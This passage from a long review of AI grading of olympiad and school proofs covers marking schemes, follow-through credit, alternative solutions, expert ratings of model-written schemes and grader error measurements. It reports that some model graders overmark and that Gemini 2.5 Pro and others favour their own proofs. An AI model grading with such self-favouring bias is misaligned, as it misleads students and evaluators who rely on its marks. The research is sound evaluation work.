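6. Add up the marks and apply the deduction or cap to the sum.

ProofGrader and RefGrader both do all of this in one model call, so a mistake at any step may not be visible in the final score.

### Finding and checking the evidence

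The passage that earns a mark may be far from where the marker expects it. In physics olympiads, students often copy their final results into a summary box. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) describes a student whose copied expression was wrong by a factor of two, although the working on other pages had the right result. The AI grader found the working and gave credit for it, whereas a program that compared the box with a stored answer would have given none.

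A solution sometimes lacks the passage a scoring point describes because the question never asked for it. The marking scheme for a problem from the 2025 International Physics Olympiad gives 0.1 points each for the behaviour of a function $v_c(r)$ at large r and at small r. In *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026), all five of the agent's solutions derived the function for every r, but some left out the two limits. The human markers deducted nothing, since the question doesn't ask for the limits. That seems fair, but the perfect score depends on that decision. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of theoretical physics problems, makes this a general rule, under which a solution must contain what the question asks for, not necessarily the steps of the reference solution. The rule can also be stricter than a marking scheme, because a correct formula isn't enough when the question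 asks for its derivation.

Mahdavi and colleagues have the grader first check a proof's overall structure by assuming that every sub-step is correct and judging whether the main steps would then solve the problem. If the task is to find the smallest number of moves, for example, a solution must propose a number, show that it is achievable and prove that no smaller number works. A grader that only reads line by line can miss that the last part is absent, because every line in the solution is correct. Next, the grader looks for errors in the sub-steps, using a list of seven types that includes proof by example, circular reasoning and invented theorems. Finally, it compares the solution with the reference and treats any contradiction as the candidate's mistake.

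The last check is only as reliable as the reference. The markers for *PHYRD* instead compare both the answer and the reference with the question. In one problem, the phrase "logarithmic derivatives with respect to N" could mean derivatives with respect to N or to log N. The markers accepted either reading if the answer stated its convention and followed it consistently.

Graders also need a rule for abandoned attempts, which are common in solutions written by models. In *PHYRD*, a solution loses no points for an error it explicitly corrects, but it does lose points for an unresolved contradiction in a required argument. ProofGrader's prompt has no such rule. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* reports that this o3-based grader sometimes gave almost no marks to a correct proof because the solution had started with a failed attempt.

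### Yes-or-no verdicts and part marks

A yes-or-no verdict is the easiest kind to check and dispute, but it doesn't allow partial credit. A half-finished step worth two marks must get either zero or two, when it should get one.

Xu and colleagues score each step of a physics solution at one of three levels: 1 for a correct step, 0.5 for the right idea with a slip, a missing condition or incomplete execution, and 0 for a wrong or irrelevant step. A lost minus sign and a missing condition that invalidates the whole argument can therefore both get 0.5. A grader model may also default to 0.5 when it is unsure. If a scheme has seven one-mark points and the grader gives half a mark for a vague mention of each, a worthless solution could get 3.5.

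A scheme can limit this discretion by specifying what earns a part mark. The scheme for Problem 2 of the 2025 USAMO gives one of the lemma's two marks for a "partial" proof, but doesn't define "partial". One proof of the lemma differentiates the polynomial until zero becomes a double root, then uses Rolle's theorem to rule this out. The scheme could give one mark for each of these steps, which would replace a vague judgement with two yes-or-no questions. But the reference solution also proves the lemma with Descartes' rule of signs, and that proof would need its own pair of scoring points. Fractional verdicts would still be useful for work that the scheme doesn't anticipate.

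### Adding up the marks

Suppose a candidate solves this USAMO problem correctly up to the lemma. The candidate then differentiates Q until its two consecutive zero coefficients are the constant term and the coefficient of x, and notes that zero is now a double root. To finish, the candidate claims that differentiating a polynomial with distinct real roots always gives another one, but supports this only with a cubic example. The claim is true for any nonconstant polynomial, but one example doesn't prove it. The grader should mark the solution like this:

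| Item in the scheme | Verdict | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction to n = k + 1 | complete | 1 of 1 |
| Pigeonhole step | complete | 2 of 2 |
| Two consecutive zeros in Q | complete | 2 of 2 |
| Proof of the lemma | partial | 1 of 2 |
| Sum | | 6 |
| Cap at 5 for a flawed lemma | applies | −1 |
| Final mark | | 5 |

Graders can assess the mathematics identically and still give different marks. A grader that omits the cap gives 6. One that applies the cap and then subtracts the scheme's one-mark penalty for minor gaps gives 4, because it penalises the same flaw twice. If it subtracts the penalty first, it gets 5 and the cap changes nothing, so it reaches the right mark by accident.

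ProofBench's rule that only the single largest deduction applies can be written as a formula. Let S be the sum of the marks for the scoring points, d the largest flat deduction that applies (or 0 if there is none) and c the lowest cap that applies (or 7). The final mark is then

$$T=\max\bigl(0,\ \min(S-d,\ c)\bigr).$$

In the example, S is 6 and c is 5. If the grader also records the flaw as a minor gap, the result is the same, because S − d is 5 too.

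The rule about the largest deduction is in the prompt that writes the schemes, but not in the scheme printed for this problem or in the flexible prompt that ProofGrader uses for marking. A grader could therefore break the rule without having been given it. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* reports that in some of the cases its experts inspected, a single flaw both lost the candidate several scoring points and triggered a deduction for a major error. This double penalty could bring a solution with real progress down to zero.

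A program can do this arithmetic more reliably than the model. The model returns its verdict on each point and a list of the deductions that apply, and the program computes the total T. The program always applies the caps, and it can reject an impossible record, such as three marks for a two-mark point. It can't detect when the model has withheld a mark for a flaw and also listed that flaw as a deduction, so the instructions still need to forbid penalizing a flaw twice. The program also needs an exception for complete proofs that take another route, since they may earn few of the listed points.

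In ProofGrader, RefGrader and the *RealMath-Eval* prompt, the model sets the total itself and writes it before the explanation. Language models write their output in order, so the total comes before the breakdown that a student reads, which is supposed to produce it. This matters less for reasoning models, which work through the problem before they write the visible answer. But asking for the total last takes no extra work and makes it more likely to match the breakdown.

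MABGrader, a grader by Ospanov and colleagues, chooses a single overall mark from 0 to 7 instead of adding up points. A model writes a justification for each possible mark, then acts as a judge and rates how fair a proposed mark is on a scale from 1 to 5. An algorithm decides which mark to have rated next, favouring marks with high ratings so far and marks with few ratings. This puts more effort into close decisions, such as between 4 and 5. A drawback is that students can't check the result by adding up points, as they can with a points-based scheme.

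### Extracting the evidence before scoring

*AutoSCORE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) splits grading between two model calls. The first takes the question, the marking scheme and the student's response, and fills in a structured record of the evidence. The second uses this record and the original materials to assign the mark.

One of their examples is a school science question about an experiment that stretches samples of plastic. Students get one mark for a valid conclusion and one mark for each of up to two improvements to the experiment. The record has a true-or-false entry for the conclusion, quotations for the conclusion and each improvement, and counts of the improvements. These entries determine the mark, so a line of code could replace the second model, but a model can also reread the response and correct the record.

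In the example, the student concludes that sample B stretched the most and suggests stating the type of plastic and the weight on each clamp. The record lists only the suggestion about weight, so the mark is two out of three. Naming the plastic may or may not deserve credit, but the record doesn't show whether the first model rejected that suggestion or missed it. Recording rejected evidence, with reasons, would help anyone handling an appeal.

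Wang and colleagues tested the method on 6,656 student responses, consisting of short answers in science, biology and English and a set of essays. They compared it with a single call to the same model, using three models from 2024. The table gives QWK for the single call and then for the two-step method:

| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.70 → 0.72 | 0.53 → 0.50 | 0.15 → 0.26 |
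| Biology | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.66 | 0.09 → 0.06 |
| English | 0.54 → 0.63 | 0.42 → 0.49 | 0.35 → 0.45 |
| Essays | 0.25 → 0.34 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.14 → 0.19 |

QWK rose in nine of the twelve comparisons. The largest consistent gains were on English and essays, where the schemes have four or five components. In biology, where the marker mostly counts key elements, the two-step method reduced exact agreement for the 70B model from 82% to 74%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra structure helps little on simple tasks, while errors in the record carry over into the mark. Human annotators checked a sample of the science records and found that the entry for a valid conclusion was right 90% of the time, but the count of design improvements was right only 72% of the time. The paper doesn't specify which of the three models produced those records.

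The method probably needs changes before it can mark proofs. A short science answer often earns a mark for mentioning something, which extraction can establish, but a proof step must be valid, so the first model would have to verify each passage as well as quote it. Wang and colleagues also wrote the record templates by hand and used no reasoning models. Separating extraction from judgement is still useful for proofs, because a teacher can see whether a wrong mark came from a missed passage or from a bad judgement about it.

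### When a later point depends on an earlier one

In most calculations, each result uses the one before. Suppose a 2 kg cart accelerates from rest at 3 m/s² for 4 seconds, then hits a stationary 4 kg cart and sticks to it. A friction force of 3 N brings the pair to a stop. The scheme gives one mark for each of four results. A candidate misreads 4 seconds as 5 but does everything else correctly:

| Scoring point | Reference value | Candidate's value | Marks without follow-through | Marks with follow-through |
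|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed before the collision | 12 m/s | 15 m/s | 0 | 0 |
| Speed after the collision | 4 m/s | 5 m/s | 0 | 1 |
| Kinetic energy after the collision | 48 J | 75 J | 0 | 1 |
| Stopping distance | 16 m | 25 m | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | | 0 | 3 |

Without follow-through credit, the candidate loses points four times for one misreading. To give follow-through credit, the grader has to recompute each later value from the candidate's earlier one. If step i applies an operation $f_i$ to the previous result, the grader checks whether $x_i=f_i(x_{i-1})$, where the x's are the candidate's values, instead of whether $x_i$ equals the reference value. This takes more work than matching numbers, because the scheme doesn't contain the value 75 J.

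The examiner decides whether to give such credit, and that decision can affect the mark more than everything else combined. *RealMath-Eval* describes a high-school student who had to simplify a trigonometric function, find its value at zero, its period and the intervals where it increases, and prove an inequality. The student rewrote 2 sin x cos x as 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. The expert gave 2 marks out of 14. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a 2025 model, identified the same error but gave 11. It gave full credit for the value at zero and the period, and follow-through credit for part of the rest.

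The cumulative marks in that study imply no follow-through credit, and by that standard the model gave far too many marks. But the prompt never mentions follow-through credit, and it includes an instruction to give partial credit according to how far the student progressed correctly. Under a scheme like AQA's, which specifies where follow-through applies, some of the extra marks might have been right. One sentence in the prompt would be enough to specify the policy.

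*RealMath-Eval* also tried a prompt that uses "follow-through" in another sense. The grader must continue an unclear solution using the student's own approach to understand it, then mark only what the student wrote. Anyone reusing prompts from several sources should check which sense each one uses.

Proofs need more caution than calculations. The candidate with the carts did later work as hard as that in the reference solution, but a false claim in a proof may make everything after it easy or leave it unsupported. When Ospanov and colleagues planted errors in solutions to the 2025 USAMO, they gave heavier penalties for errors in fundamental parts, such as the use of base 2n in Problem 1, because a gap there usually loses marks under other criteria too. A grader that judges each point separately may give credit for later steps that no longer prove anything.

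A grader can test whether a mistake is local by replacing the candidate's wrong result with the right one. If the later argument still works with only the values changed, the mistake is local and the grader should deduct points for it only once. If the later argument needs the false claim and no true statement can take its place, the grader should withhold the later points as well.

Mahdavi and colleagues have the grader collect the information for such a test. For each error, the grader traces which later claims, sub-steps and main steps rely on the error and whether the conclusion still holds. The prompt still allows partial credit for correct main steps, but it doesn't specify when a later step should lose marks for an error carried over from an earlier one. A grader could therefore use the same trace to justify deducting marks once or at every point that relies on the error.

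### Four ways to mark an alternative solution

When a candidate takes a different route from the reference solution, the grader can match each step to the scoring point with the same logical role, as ProofGrader does. Its prompt ranks mathematical validity first, any constraints in the problem second, and the marking scheme third, and it forbids deductions for omitting steps that the candidate's method doesn't need. This *mapping* keeps one scale for everyone and allows partial credit, but steps with no counterpart in the scheme have no set value.

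To map an alternative main step to the reference solution, RefGrader's prompt requires that the step give an equivalent insight into the problem, that the steps after it still be valid, and that it not contradict the reference solution. An incomplete alternative step gets no credit, even when its central idea is right. A candidate halfway through such a step can therefore get nothing, while one halfway through the reference solution's version gets half the marks.

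The rule is harsh, but it guards against giving too much credit for incomplete work. In another case from *RealMath-Eval*, students had to find the value of a parameter that makes a sequence geometric, and then calculate a related sum. One student assumed that the sequence was geometric, derived the right value from that assumption and stopped, without showing that this value actually makes the sequence geometric or attempting the second part. The expert gave 1 mark out of 14. Gemini 3 Pro Preview graded the work as a valid alternative method and gave it 7. A fairer rule than all or nothing would give credit for what the fragment proves, provided that the grader states exactly what that is.

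A second approach is to mark the solution against several schemes and keep the highest total. This suits exams with more than one official solution, such as 4 of the 13 physics olympiad exams in *HiPhO* (2025). Each scheme fits its own route, so the grader has less mapping to do. But the grader has to mark the solution once per scheme, and there is still no scheme for a route that nobody has written down.

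Keeping the highest total also raises marks. Suppose a solution deserves the same mark under two schemes, and the grader's errors under each are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The higher of the two totals exceeds the deserved mark by σ/√π on average, which is about 0.56 marks if σ is one mark. The effect is small for a strong solution that clearly follows one route, because its total under the other scheme is much lower. It matters more for weak solutions that make a little progress on every route, and graders already tend to mark these too generously.

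RefGrader avoids this bias by first choosing the most similar reference solution, then marking only against that solution's scheme. This takes only one round of marking, and the scheme is likely to suit the candidate's method. The match can be wrong, however, when two solutions start alike and then diverge. If several reference solutions are similarly close, marking against the best two and investigating any large difference in marks would be safer than relying on either the closest match or the highest mark.

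The remaining option is to judge the candidate's own derivation without a scheme, as Xu and colleagues do for physics. This treats every solution method alike and works even when the reference solution is unusual. However, the steps come from the response, so the grader no longer applies the same list to every candidate. Averaging over those steps also leaves out any that are missing, so a solution that stops halfway without a mistake could get a perfect average unless the grader separately checks that it is complete.

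Complete solutions are the easiest to grade fairly. The human markers in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) gave full credit to any valid alternative method that showed enough reasoning. A grader model can do the same by first checking whether a solution is complete and correct, and giving it full marks if so. It then needs mapping or a second scheme only for unfinished or flawed work, where the amount of partial credit is uncertain.

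## Expert reviews of model-written marking schemes

A wrong mark can come from a bad marking scheme or from a grader that misapplies a good one. The simplest way to check the scheme is to ask experienced markers whether they would use it, as Sawada and colleagues did on a small scale with GPT-4's schemes in 2023. A later study used expert ratings to choose the model and prompt for writing the schemes. Another also had its reviewers mark solutions with the schemes, which makes it possible to estimate how much each source of error contributes.

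### The ratings of ProofBench's schemes

For ProofBench, two experts independently rated each scheme from 0 to 3:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Completely incorrect |
| 1 | Seems reasonable, but doesn't clearly define what separates one mark from the next |
| 2 | Mostly correct, with details to improve, such as special cases |
| 3 | As good as a scheme by an expert human marker |

In the first round, described in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote schemes for 18 problems. The experts preferred Gemini's schemes overall. The experts' ratings differed by more than one point in only three cases, but this is weak evidence of agreement because the scale is so short. If most ratings are 2 or 3, two experts rating at random would rarely differ by more than a point.

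The second round compared prompts with and without example schemes on 36 problems. The first expert preferred the scheme written without examples on 13 problems and the one written with examples on 10. For the second expert, the counts were 17 and 8. If the two prompts were equally good, a lead at least as large as the second expert's would occur by chance about one time in nine, so the review gives little reason to prefer either prompt.

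Both experts gave 35 of 36 schemes in this round a 2 or a 3. The comparison needed two schemes per problem, so this figure presumably covers only one of the two sets. In the final dataset, the experts judged about 85% of the schemes to be reasonable and high-quality. The paper doesn't report how many schemes got a 3, so it is unclear how many were as good as an expert's.

The experts' written comments are harsher than their ratings, and a scheme could evidently get a 2 while giving marks for work that deserves none. Many schemes gave partial credit for stating a lemma, definition or formula without proving it or showing why it matters, which the experts considered the most serious problem. Several schemes also deducted marks for small calculation errors, against the prompt's instructions. This happened so often that the experts stopped commenting on every case. The team revised the prompt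 again after this round, so the final schemes may be better.

A faulty scheme affects everyone who attempts the problem, so the error doesn't average out over a class. If each scheme has an 85% chance of being good, independently of the others, the schemes for a six-problem exam have a 38% chance of all being good. Anyone using such schemes for real marks should therefore check every scheme, not just a sample.

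The expert marks in ProofBench aren't an independent check on the marking schemes. The experts could see the schemes while marking, though they were free to depart from them, and they could also consult an AI-generated judgement. If a scheme undervalues a step, the expert and the grader model may both undervalue it and so agree.

### The Trojsten study

Zahradník and Šuppa (2025), in *Trojsten Benchmark*, collected 1,108 mathematics, physics and programming problems from Slovak high-school competitions, each with a reference solution. GPT-4, which they used through an interface version dated December 2023, turned reference solutions into schemes worth 10 marks and then marked candidate solutions from 0 to 10. (The abstract mentions a 5-point scale, but that is the scale on which reviewers rated the schemes.)

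The prompt for writing a scheme instructs the model to give every detail needed to judge a solution, including all relevant equations and numerical results. The grader needs these details because the marking prompt contains only the scheme and the candidate's solution. Without the problem or the reference solution, the grader cannot detect errors in the scheme.

Five university students who had experience marking these competitions reviewed 60 schemes, 20 from each subject, with at least two reviewers for each problem. They rated the schemes from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average rating was 3.98, the median 4 and the standard deviation 0.93.

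The reviewers often disagreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24. Like QWK, Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, but in its usual form it counts every disagreement equally, so a 4 against a 5 lowers kappa as much as a 1 against a 5. With ratings spread like these, two reviewers would agree by chance on roughly a third of the schemes, so a kappa of 0.24 means that they actually agreed on about half. The average rating of 3.98 is therefore a fair summary of the whole set, but a single reviewer's rating is weak evidence of a particular scheme's quality.

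Zahradník and Šuppa also had GPT-4 mark the reference solutions to 112 problems with the schemes derived from them. The solutions averaged 9.6 out of 10, and most got full marks. This test can detect a scheme that contradicts the solution it came from, but not one that is too lenient, because a lenient scheme also gives the reference solution full marks.

The reviewers found these faults in the schemes:

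- 45.2% had minor errors, such as an equation copied incorrectly.
- 9.7% expected students to include every method that the reference solution mentioned.
- 6.5% led GPT-4 to withhold marks from correct alternative solutions.
- 6.5% were so broad that incomplete or incorrect solutions could score highly.

These percentages correspond to whole numbers of schemes out of 31 or 62, but not out of 60, so the sample size is unclear. If it was 31, each of the last two faults occurred in just two schemes.

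The reference-solution test would miss the second fault, because a reference solution that presents two methods earns full marks under a scheme that requires both, while a student who gives one complete method does not. The first fault may also be more than "minor". A human marker would recognise a miscopied equation, but a grader given only the scheme may penalise students who got the equation right.

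One of GPT-4's schemes, for a problem about three kinds of T-shirt packed in six boxes, shows a different weakness. Let M, F and P be the total numbers of each kind. In every box, the number of F-shirts equals the number of P-shirts in the other five boxes, and the number of M-shirts equals the number of F-shirts in the other five. Adding over the boxes gives F = 5P and M = 5F, so the total is 25P + 5P + P = 31P, a multiple of 31.

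GPT-4 divided this into ten scoring points of one mark each. A student gets two marks for defining the variables for the totals and for the individual boxes, and a third for stating that the total is M + F + P, all without making any progress on the problem. Another student might explain in words that each P-shirt accounts for one F-shirt in each of the other five boxes, so F = 5P, and then repeat the argument for M. This proof is complete, but a strict grader could deduct as many as five marks because it never defines variables for individual boxes or adds up equations. Reviewers may easily miss such problems because every line of the scheme is mathematically correct.

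### How much of the error comes from the scheme?

The reviewers also marked about 120 model-written solutions, two for each scheme. They marked them once by following the scheme and once as they normally would, without it. Let G be GPT-4's mark for a solution, S the reviewer's mark using the scheme, and F the reviewer's free mark. Then

$$G-F=(G-S)+(S-F).$$

The first bracket is the *application error*, since GPT-4 and the reviewer used the same scheme. The second is the *scheme error*, the difference that the scheme makes to a human marker. Averages add up in the same way. GPT-4 gave 0.90 marks more than the reviewers did with the scheme, and 1.11 more than they did without it, so

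$$1.11=0.90+0.21.$$

About four-fifths of the excess marks GPT-4 gave therefore came from misapplying the scheme. This fits the reviewers' complaint that GPT-4 overlooked reasoning flaws they would have penalized. GPT-4 could also be too strict, and in one case it did not treat L = R and R = L as equivalent.

The average absolute gaps were 1.05 marks between GPT-4 and reviewers using the scheme, and 1.87 between GPT-4 and reviewers marking freely. It is tempting to subtract these too and attribute 0.82 marks to the scheme. But absolute gaps ignore direction, so they don't add up as signed gaps do. Two invented solutions show the difference:

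| | Free mark F | Scheme mark S | GPT-4's mark G | G − S | S − F | G − F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First solution | 4 | 6 | 7 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Second solution | 6 | 4 | 5 | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Average signed gap | | | | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Average absolute gap | | | | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The signed averages add up correctly. Subtracting the absolute averages would give a scheme error of 2 − 1 = 1 instead of the correct 2, because GPT-4's over-marking of the second solution partly offsets the scheme's under-marking in the total.

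The subtraction does give a lower limit, because |G − F| is at most |G − S| + |S − F| for any solution. The average of |S − F| in the Trojsten study must therefore be at least 1.87 − 1.05 = 0.82 marks and, by the same reasoning, at most 1.87 + 1.05 = 2.92. The scheme's average signed effect was only +0.21, so it must have raised some marks and lowered others. It added little to the generosity but may have contributed a lot to the errors in individual marks.

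Some of that variation is human inconsistency, because a person may give the same solution two different marks even without a scheme. The reviewers' kappa for free marking was only 0.35. But if the same reviewer marked a solution both with and without the scheme, the first mark probably influenced the second, which would make the scheme's effect look smaller. The study gives no margins of error, so 0.21 is only approximate.

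Zahradník and Šuppa also tested GPT-4 on 50 student solutions that an organiser had marked during the real competitions. GPT-4 gave on average 1.1 marks more than the organiser, almost the same bias as before, but the average absolute gap was larger, at 2.2 marks. Nobody marked these solutions by hand with the schemes, so the two sources of error can't be separated. Zahradník and Šuppa recommend using such marks only as a hint for human markers.

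Graders newer than GPT-4 may apply marking schemes more faithfully, in which case a larger share of the remaining error will come from the schemes themselves.

In some other tasks, flawed marking schemes already cause most of the grading errors. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had model judges choose the better of two responses to instructions in areas such as chat, coding and science. Each judge used its own criteria first, then criteria written by human experts. With the experts' criteria, GPT-5.1's accuracy rose from 54.6% to 82.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 60.4% to 82.5%. The rest of the procedure stayed the same, so these gains came from the change in criteria.

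One instruction, for example, asks for the savings on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human criteria reward a response that asks for the rate, while the model's criteria reward a correct calculation with an invented rate. Here, a model has to work out what a good response would contain from the instruction alone, whereas GPT-4 in the Trojsten study could read this from a worked solution. This difference probably explains much of the contrast, although neither study tests it. Zhang and colleagues also selected pairs that would mislead a superficial judge.

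### Model-written and human-written schemes compared

Another way to assess a scheme is to compare it with one that an expert wrote for the same question. *RubricRAG* (2026) did this for medical and research questions and found that criteria written by models without examples shared little wording with human ones and matched them only moderately in meaning. However, a scheme that differs from the expert's can still produce good marks.

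An older study measured both. Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, had Mixtral 8x7B, an early open model, write marking rules for 12 middle-school science questions. They measured the match with human-written rules by an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's rules that match a human rule with the share of human rules that the model found. Mixtral then marked 100 student answers to each question with each set of rules:

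| Rules given to Mixtral | Match with human rules (F1) | Answers given the human grade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 34.8% |
| Model-written, after seeing other questions' rules and some graded answers | 0.35 | 48.4% |
| Model-written, after seeing one other question's rules | 0.58 | 49.2% |
| Model-written, after seeing 11 other questions' rules | 0.66 | 49.4% |
| The same, plus human descriptions of each grade | 0.75 | 54.6% |
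| Human-written | 1 | 50.4% |

Wu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.94 between how closely the rules match the human ones and how accurate the marking is, and conclude that better rules lead to better marking. But the correlation rests on these six rows, four of which are within two percentage points of each other. Rules with an F1 of only 0.35 worked almost as well as the human ones. The best model-written rules beat the human rules by four points, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 9 to 12 points between questions. Having some rules clearly helped, but their similarity to the human rules mattered much less.

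The rules with the lowest match show why a scheme should not be judged only by the marks it produces. After seeing graded answers, Mixtral tended to write rules that listed keywords without any reasoning. One rule required only that the student's model show the water molecules before and after heating, without specifying how their motion should change. Such rules work as long as students who mention the right things usually understand them, but students who learn what earns marks can supply the keywords alone. A human reviewer can spot this fault immediately, even when the agreement figures look normal.

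Conversely, sensible human schemes can lead to poor marks. *Learnable Assessment Skills for LLM-based Automated Scoring* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested schemes on ten short-answer questions marked from 0 to 2 or 0 to 3. Qwen3.5-9B, a small 2026 model, wrote the schemes from the questions alone and marked the answers. It started from one of three prompts: a single sentence, a short paragraph or a detailed five-step procedure.

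They then tuned the instructions for writing schemes. Qwen marked a batch of about 100 answers that already had human marks, and GPT-5.4 examined the errors and proposed better general rules for writing a scheme. The team kept a change only if it raised QWK on a separate set of answers. Averaging the published QWK values over the ten questions gives:

| Scheme | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
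| Model-written, one-sentence prompt | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Model-written, short-paragraph prompt | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Model-written, five-step prompt | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Expert-written | 0.55 | – |
| No scheme | 0.49 | – |

Before tuning, the model's schemes beat the expert's in only 7 of 30 comparisons and were worse than no scheme in 19 of 30. On one question, the scheme from the five-step prompt reduced QWK from 0.59 to 0.11. After tuning, the model's schemes beat the expert's in 21 of 30 comparisons.

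The "before" column applies to a teacher with a new exam, because tuning requires hundreds of answers that people have already marked. Instructions tuned on one question usually helped on another, but they rarely worked as well as instructions tuned on that other question. A teacher with a worked solution may get better results than those before tuning, since Qwen had to predict what a good answer should contain without one.

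The expert schemes lowered QWK on four of the ten questions compared with no scheme, though by only 0.001 on one of them. Wang, Xia and colleagues blame phrases such as "a thoughtful and thorough examination of the text", which trained human markers know how to interpret. They attribute the tuned schemes' success to explicit elements and boundaries that suit a language model, not to objectively better criteria.

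That style has limits too. One question asks markers to judge how critical a stance the student takes, which is a matter of degree. Tuning from the short-paragraph prompt made the scheme stricter about required elements. Zero-mark answers wrongly given one mark fell from 51 to 9, but one-mark answers wrongly given zero rose from 11 to 82.

### From a good rating to a good mark

Reviewers can recognise wrong equations, credit for trivial work and missing methods, so their approval is good evidence that a scheme is broadly sound. But Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* that a model writing schemes for public test questions usually lacks the curriculum goals and marking policies that a teacher would use. Its schemes can therefore be too generic or reward the wrong things, and a reviewer from outside the course might not notice.

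Approval may also depend on how thorough a scheme looks. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), annotators ranked criteria for long research answers by coverage and usability, and preferred the study's automatically written criteria to human-written ones. Good coverage isn't enough, though. GPT-4's T-shirt scheme covers every step of the reference solution but gives three marks for almost no work.

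A rating also can't show how a particular grader will read the scheme. The Trojsten reviewers mostly approved of GPT-4's schemes, but GPT-4 graded almost a full mark too generously when it used them. Approval of one scheme doesn't carry over to another generated from the same prompt, because regenerating the schemes made the marks less accurate in ProofBench's test with substituted schemes.

The three marks in the Trojsten study suggest a better check that a teacher can do on a small scale. Before using a scheme, the teacher marks a few solutions freely, including a weak one, a half-finished one and one with an unusual method. A colleague and the grader model then each mark the same solutions with the scheme. If the colleague's marks differ from the teacher's, the scheme probably needs editing. If only the model's marks differ, the scheme may be fine for people, but the teacher needs to make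 its wording clearer for the model, improve the model's instructions or use a stronger model.

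## Controlled comparisons of graders with and without a marking scheme

To measure how much a marking scheme helps, two 2025 studies of olympiad proofs each had a model mark the same solutions with and without one, then compared both sets of marks with experts' marks. In both studies, a scheme brought the model's marks much closer to the experts', but the studies seem to disagree about whether extra grading stages and repeated runs help. In one study, the experts and the model used the same schemes, which accounts for part of the agreement between them.

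### ProofBench: four kinds of context

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* tested graders on the 435 proofs in ProofBench. The set has 145 problems, and o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote one proof per problem. Three of the study's five experts marked the proofs. For 60 of the problems, two experts marked every proof independently, and their marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. They discussed any larger difference and agreed on a mark.

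Six models then marked the proofs in four conditions: with no context beyond the problem, with the reference solution, with the marking scheme, and with both. All six models date from 2025 except GPT-4o, which is from 2024. The table gives the MAE in marks:

| Grader | No context | Reference | Scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
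| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The scheme helped every model, and it helped more than the reference solution did. With o3, within-one agreement rose from 49.5% with no context to 65.3% with the reference, 72.8% with the scheme and 76.5% with both. The experts' agreement was well above that, at 87.5%, but the comparison is loose because their figure covers only the 60 problems that two experts marked.

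DeepSeek-R1 gained a mark and a half from the marking scheme and almost nothing from the reference solution. A reference solution shows a complete proof but not how many marks a partial proof should get. Without a scheme, the grader has to set those marks itself and may set them differently for each candidate.

The experts' average mark was about 2.4, so a grader that gave every proof zero would have had an MAE of about 2.4. GPT-4o with no context had a higher MAE than that, and so did DeepSeek-R1 whenever it had no marking scheme.

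Besides making generous graders stricter, the schemes helped the graders rank proofs correctly. The study measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares pairs of proofs of the same problem and runs from −1 (every pair in the wrong order) to 1 (every pair in the right order). Compared with no context, the scheme raised tau for all six models, from 0.44 to 0.48 for o3 and from 0.10 to 0.45 for DeepSeek-R1.

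Adding the reference solution to the scheme improved only o3's grading. The reference raised the marks given by each of the six models, by 0.3 to 0.8 on average. With the scheme alone, o3 marked 0.38 too low, so the increase brought its bias almost exactly to zero. GPT-5 went from 0.18 too low to 0.30 too high, and the other four models were already too generous. So o3 may have done better with both partly because two errors happened to cancel.

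*QED-Nano* also found that adding a reference solution to the marking scheme made graders slightly less accurate. This happened in all three settings it tested, which used OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models from 2025 and varied the model's size and how long it reasoned. For example, the error of GPT-OSS-20B with medium reasoning rose from 1.19 to 1.26. The paper measured error against Gemini 3 Pro's marks rather than an expert's. But the error measure subtracts each grader's average mark for a problem before comparing, so a uniform rise in generosity can't explain the result.

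A marking scheme doesn't make a grader accurate if the grader can't apply it. With a scheme, Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, still gave over three marks too many on average, and its MAE fell only from 3.95 to 3.19. The MAE of Qwen3-235B, a larger open model from 2025, fell from 2.63 to 1.35.

Schemes don't remove favouritism either. Even with the reference and the scheme, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own proofs 1.42 marks too many, compared with 0.45 too many for DeepSeek-R1's and 0.09 too few for o3's. Self-preference seems to explain only part of this gap, because the other two graders also overrated Gemini's proofs, by 0.31 marks (o3) and 0.96 marks (DeepSeek-R1). After a rough adjustment for how generous each grader is overall, and for how generously the three graders treat each model's proofs, each grader still favours its own proofs by about 0.2 to 0.4 marks. This includes o3, even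 though it gave its own proofs too few marks.

### Strict and flexible instructions

The results above come from flexible instructions, which tell the grader to follow the scheme but give equal credit for valid alternatives. The study also tried strict instructions, which penalise any departure from the scheme, and basic ones with little guidance. Three of the models marked with each version, always with both the reference and the scheme. The table gives the MAE, with the bias in brackets:

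| Grader | Flexible | Strict | Basic |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 (−0.01) | 1.10 (−0.30) | 1.04 (+0.17) |
| o4-mini | 1.37 (+0.76) | 1.27 (+0.40) | 1.36 (+0.72) |
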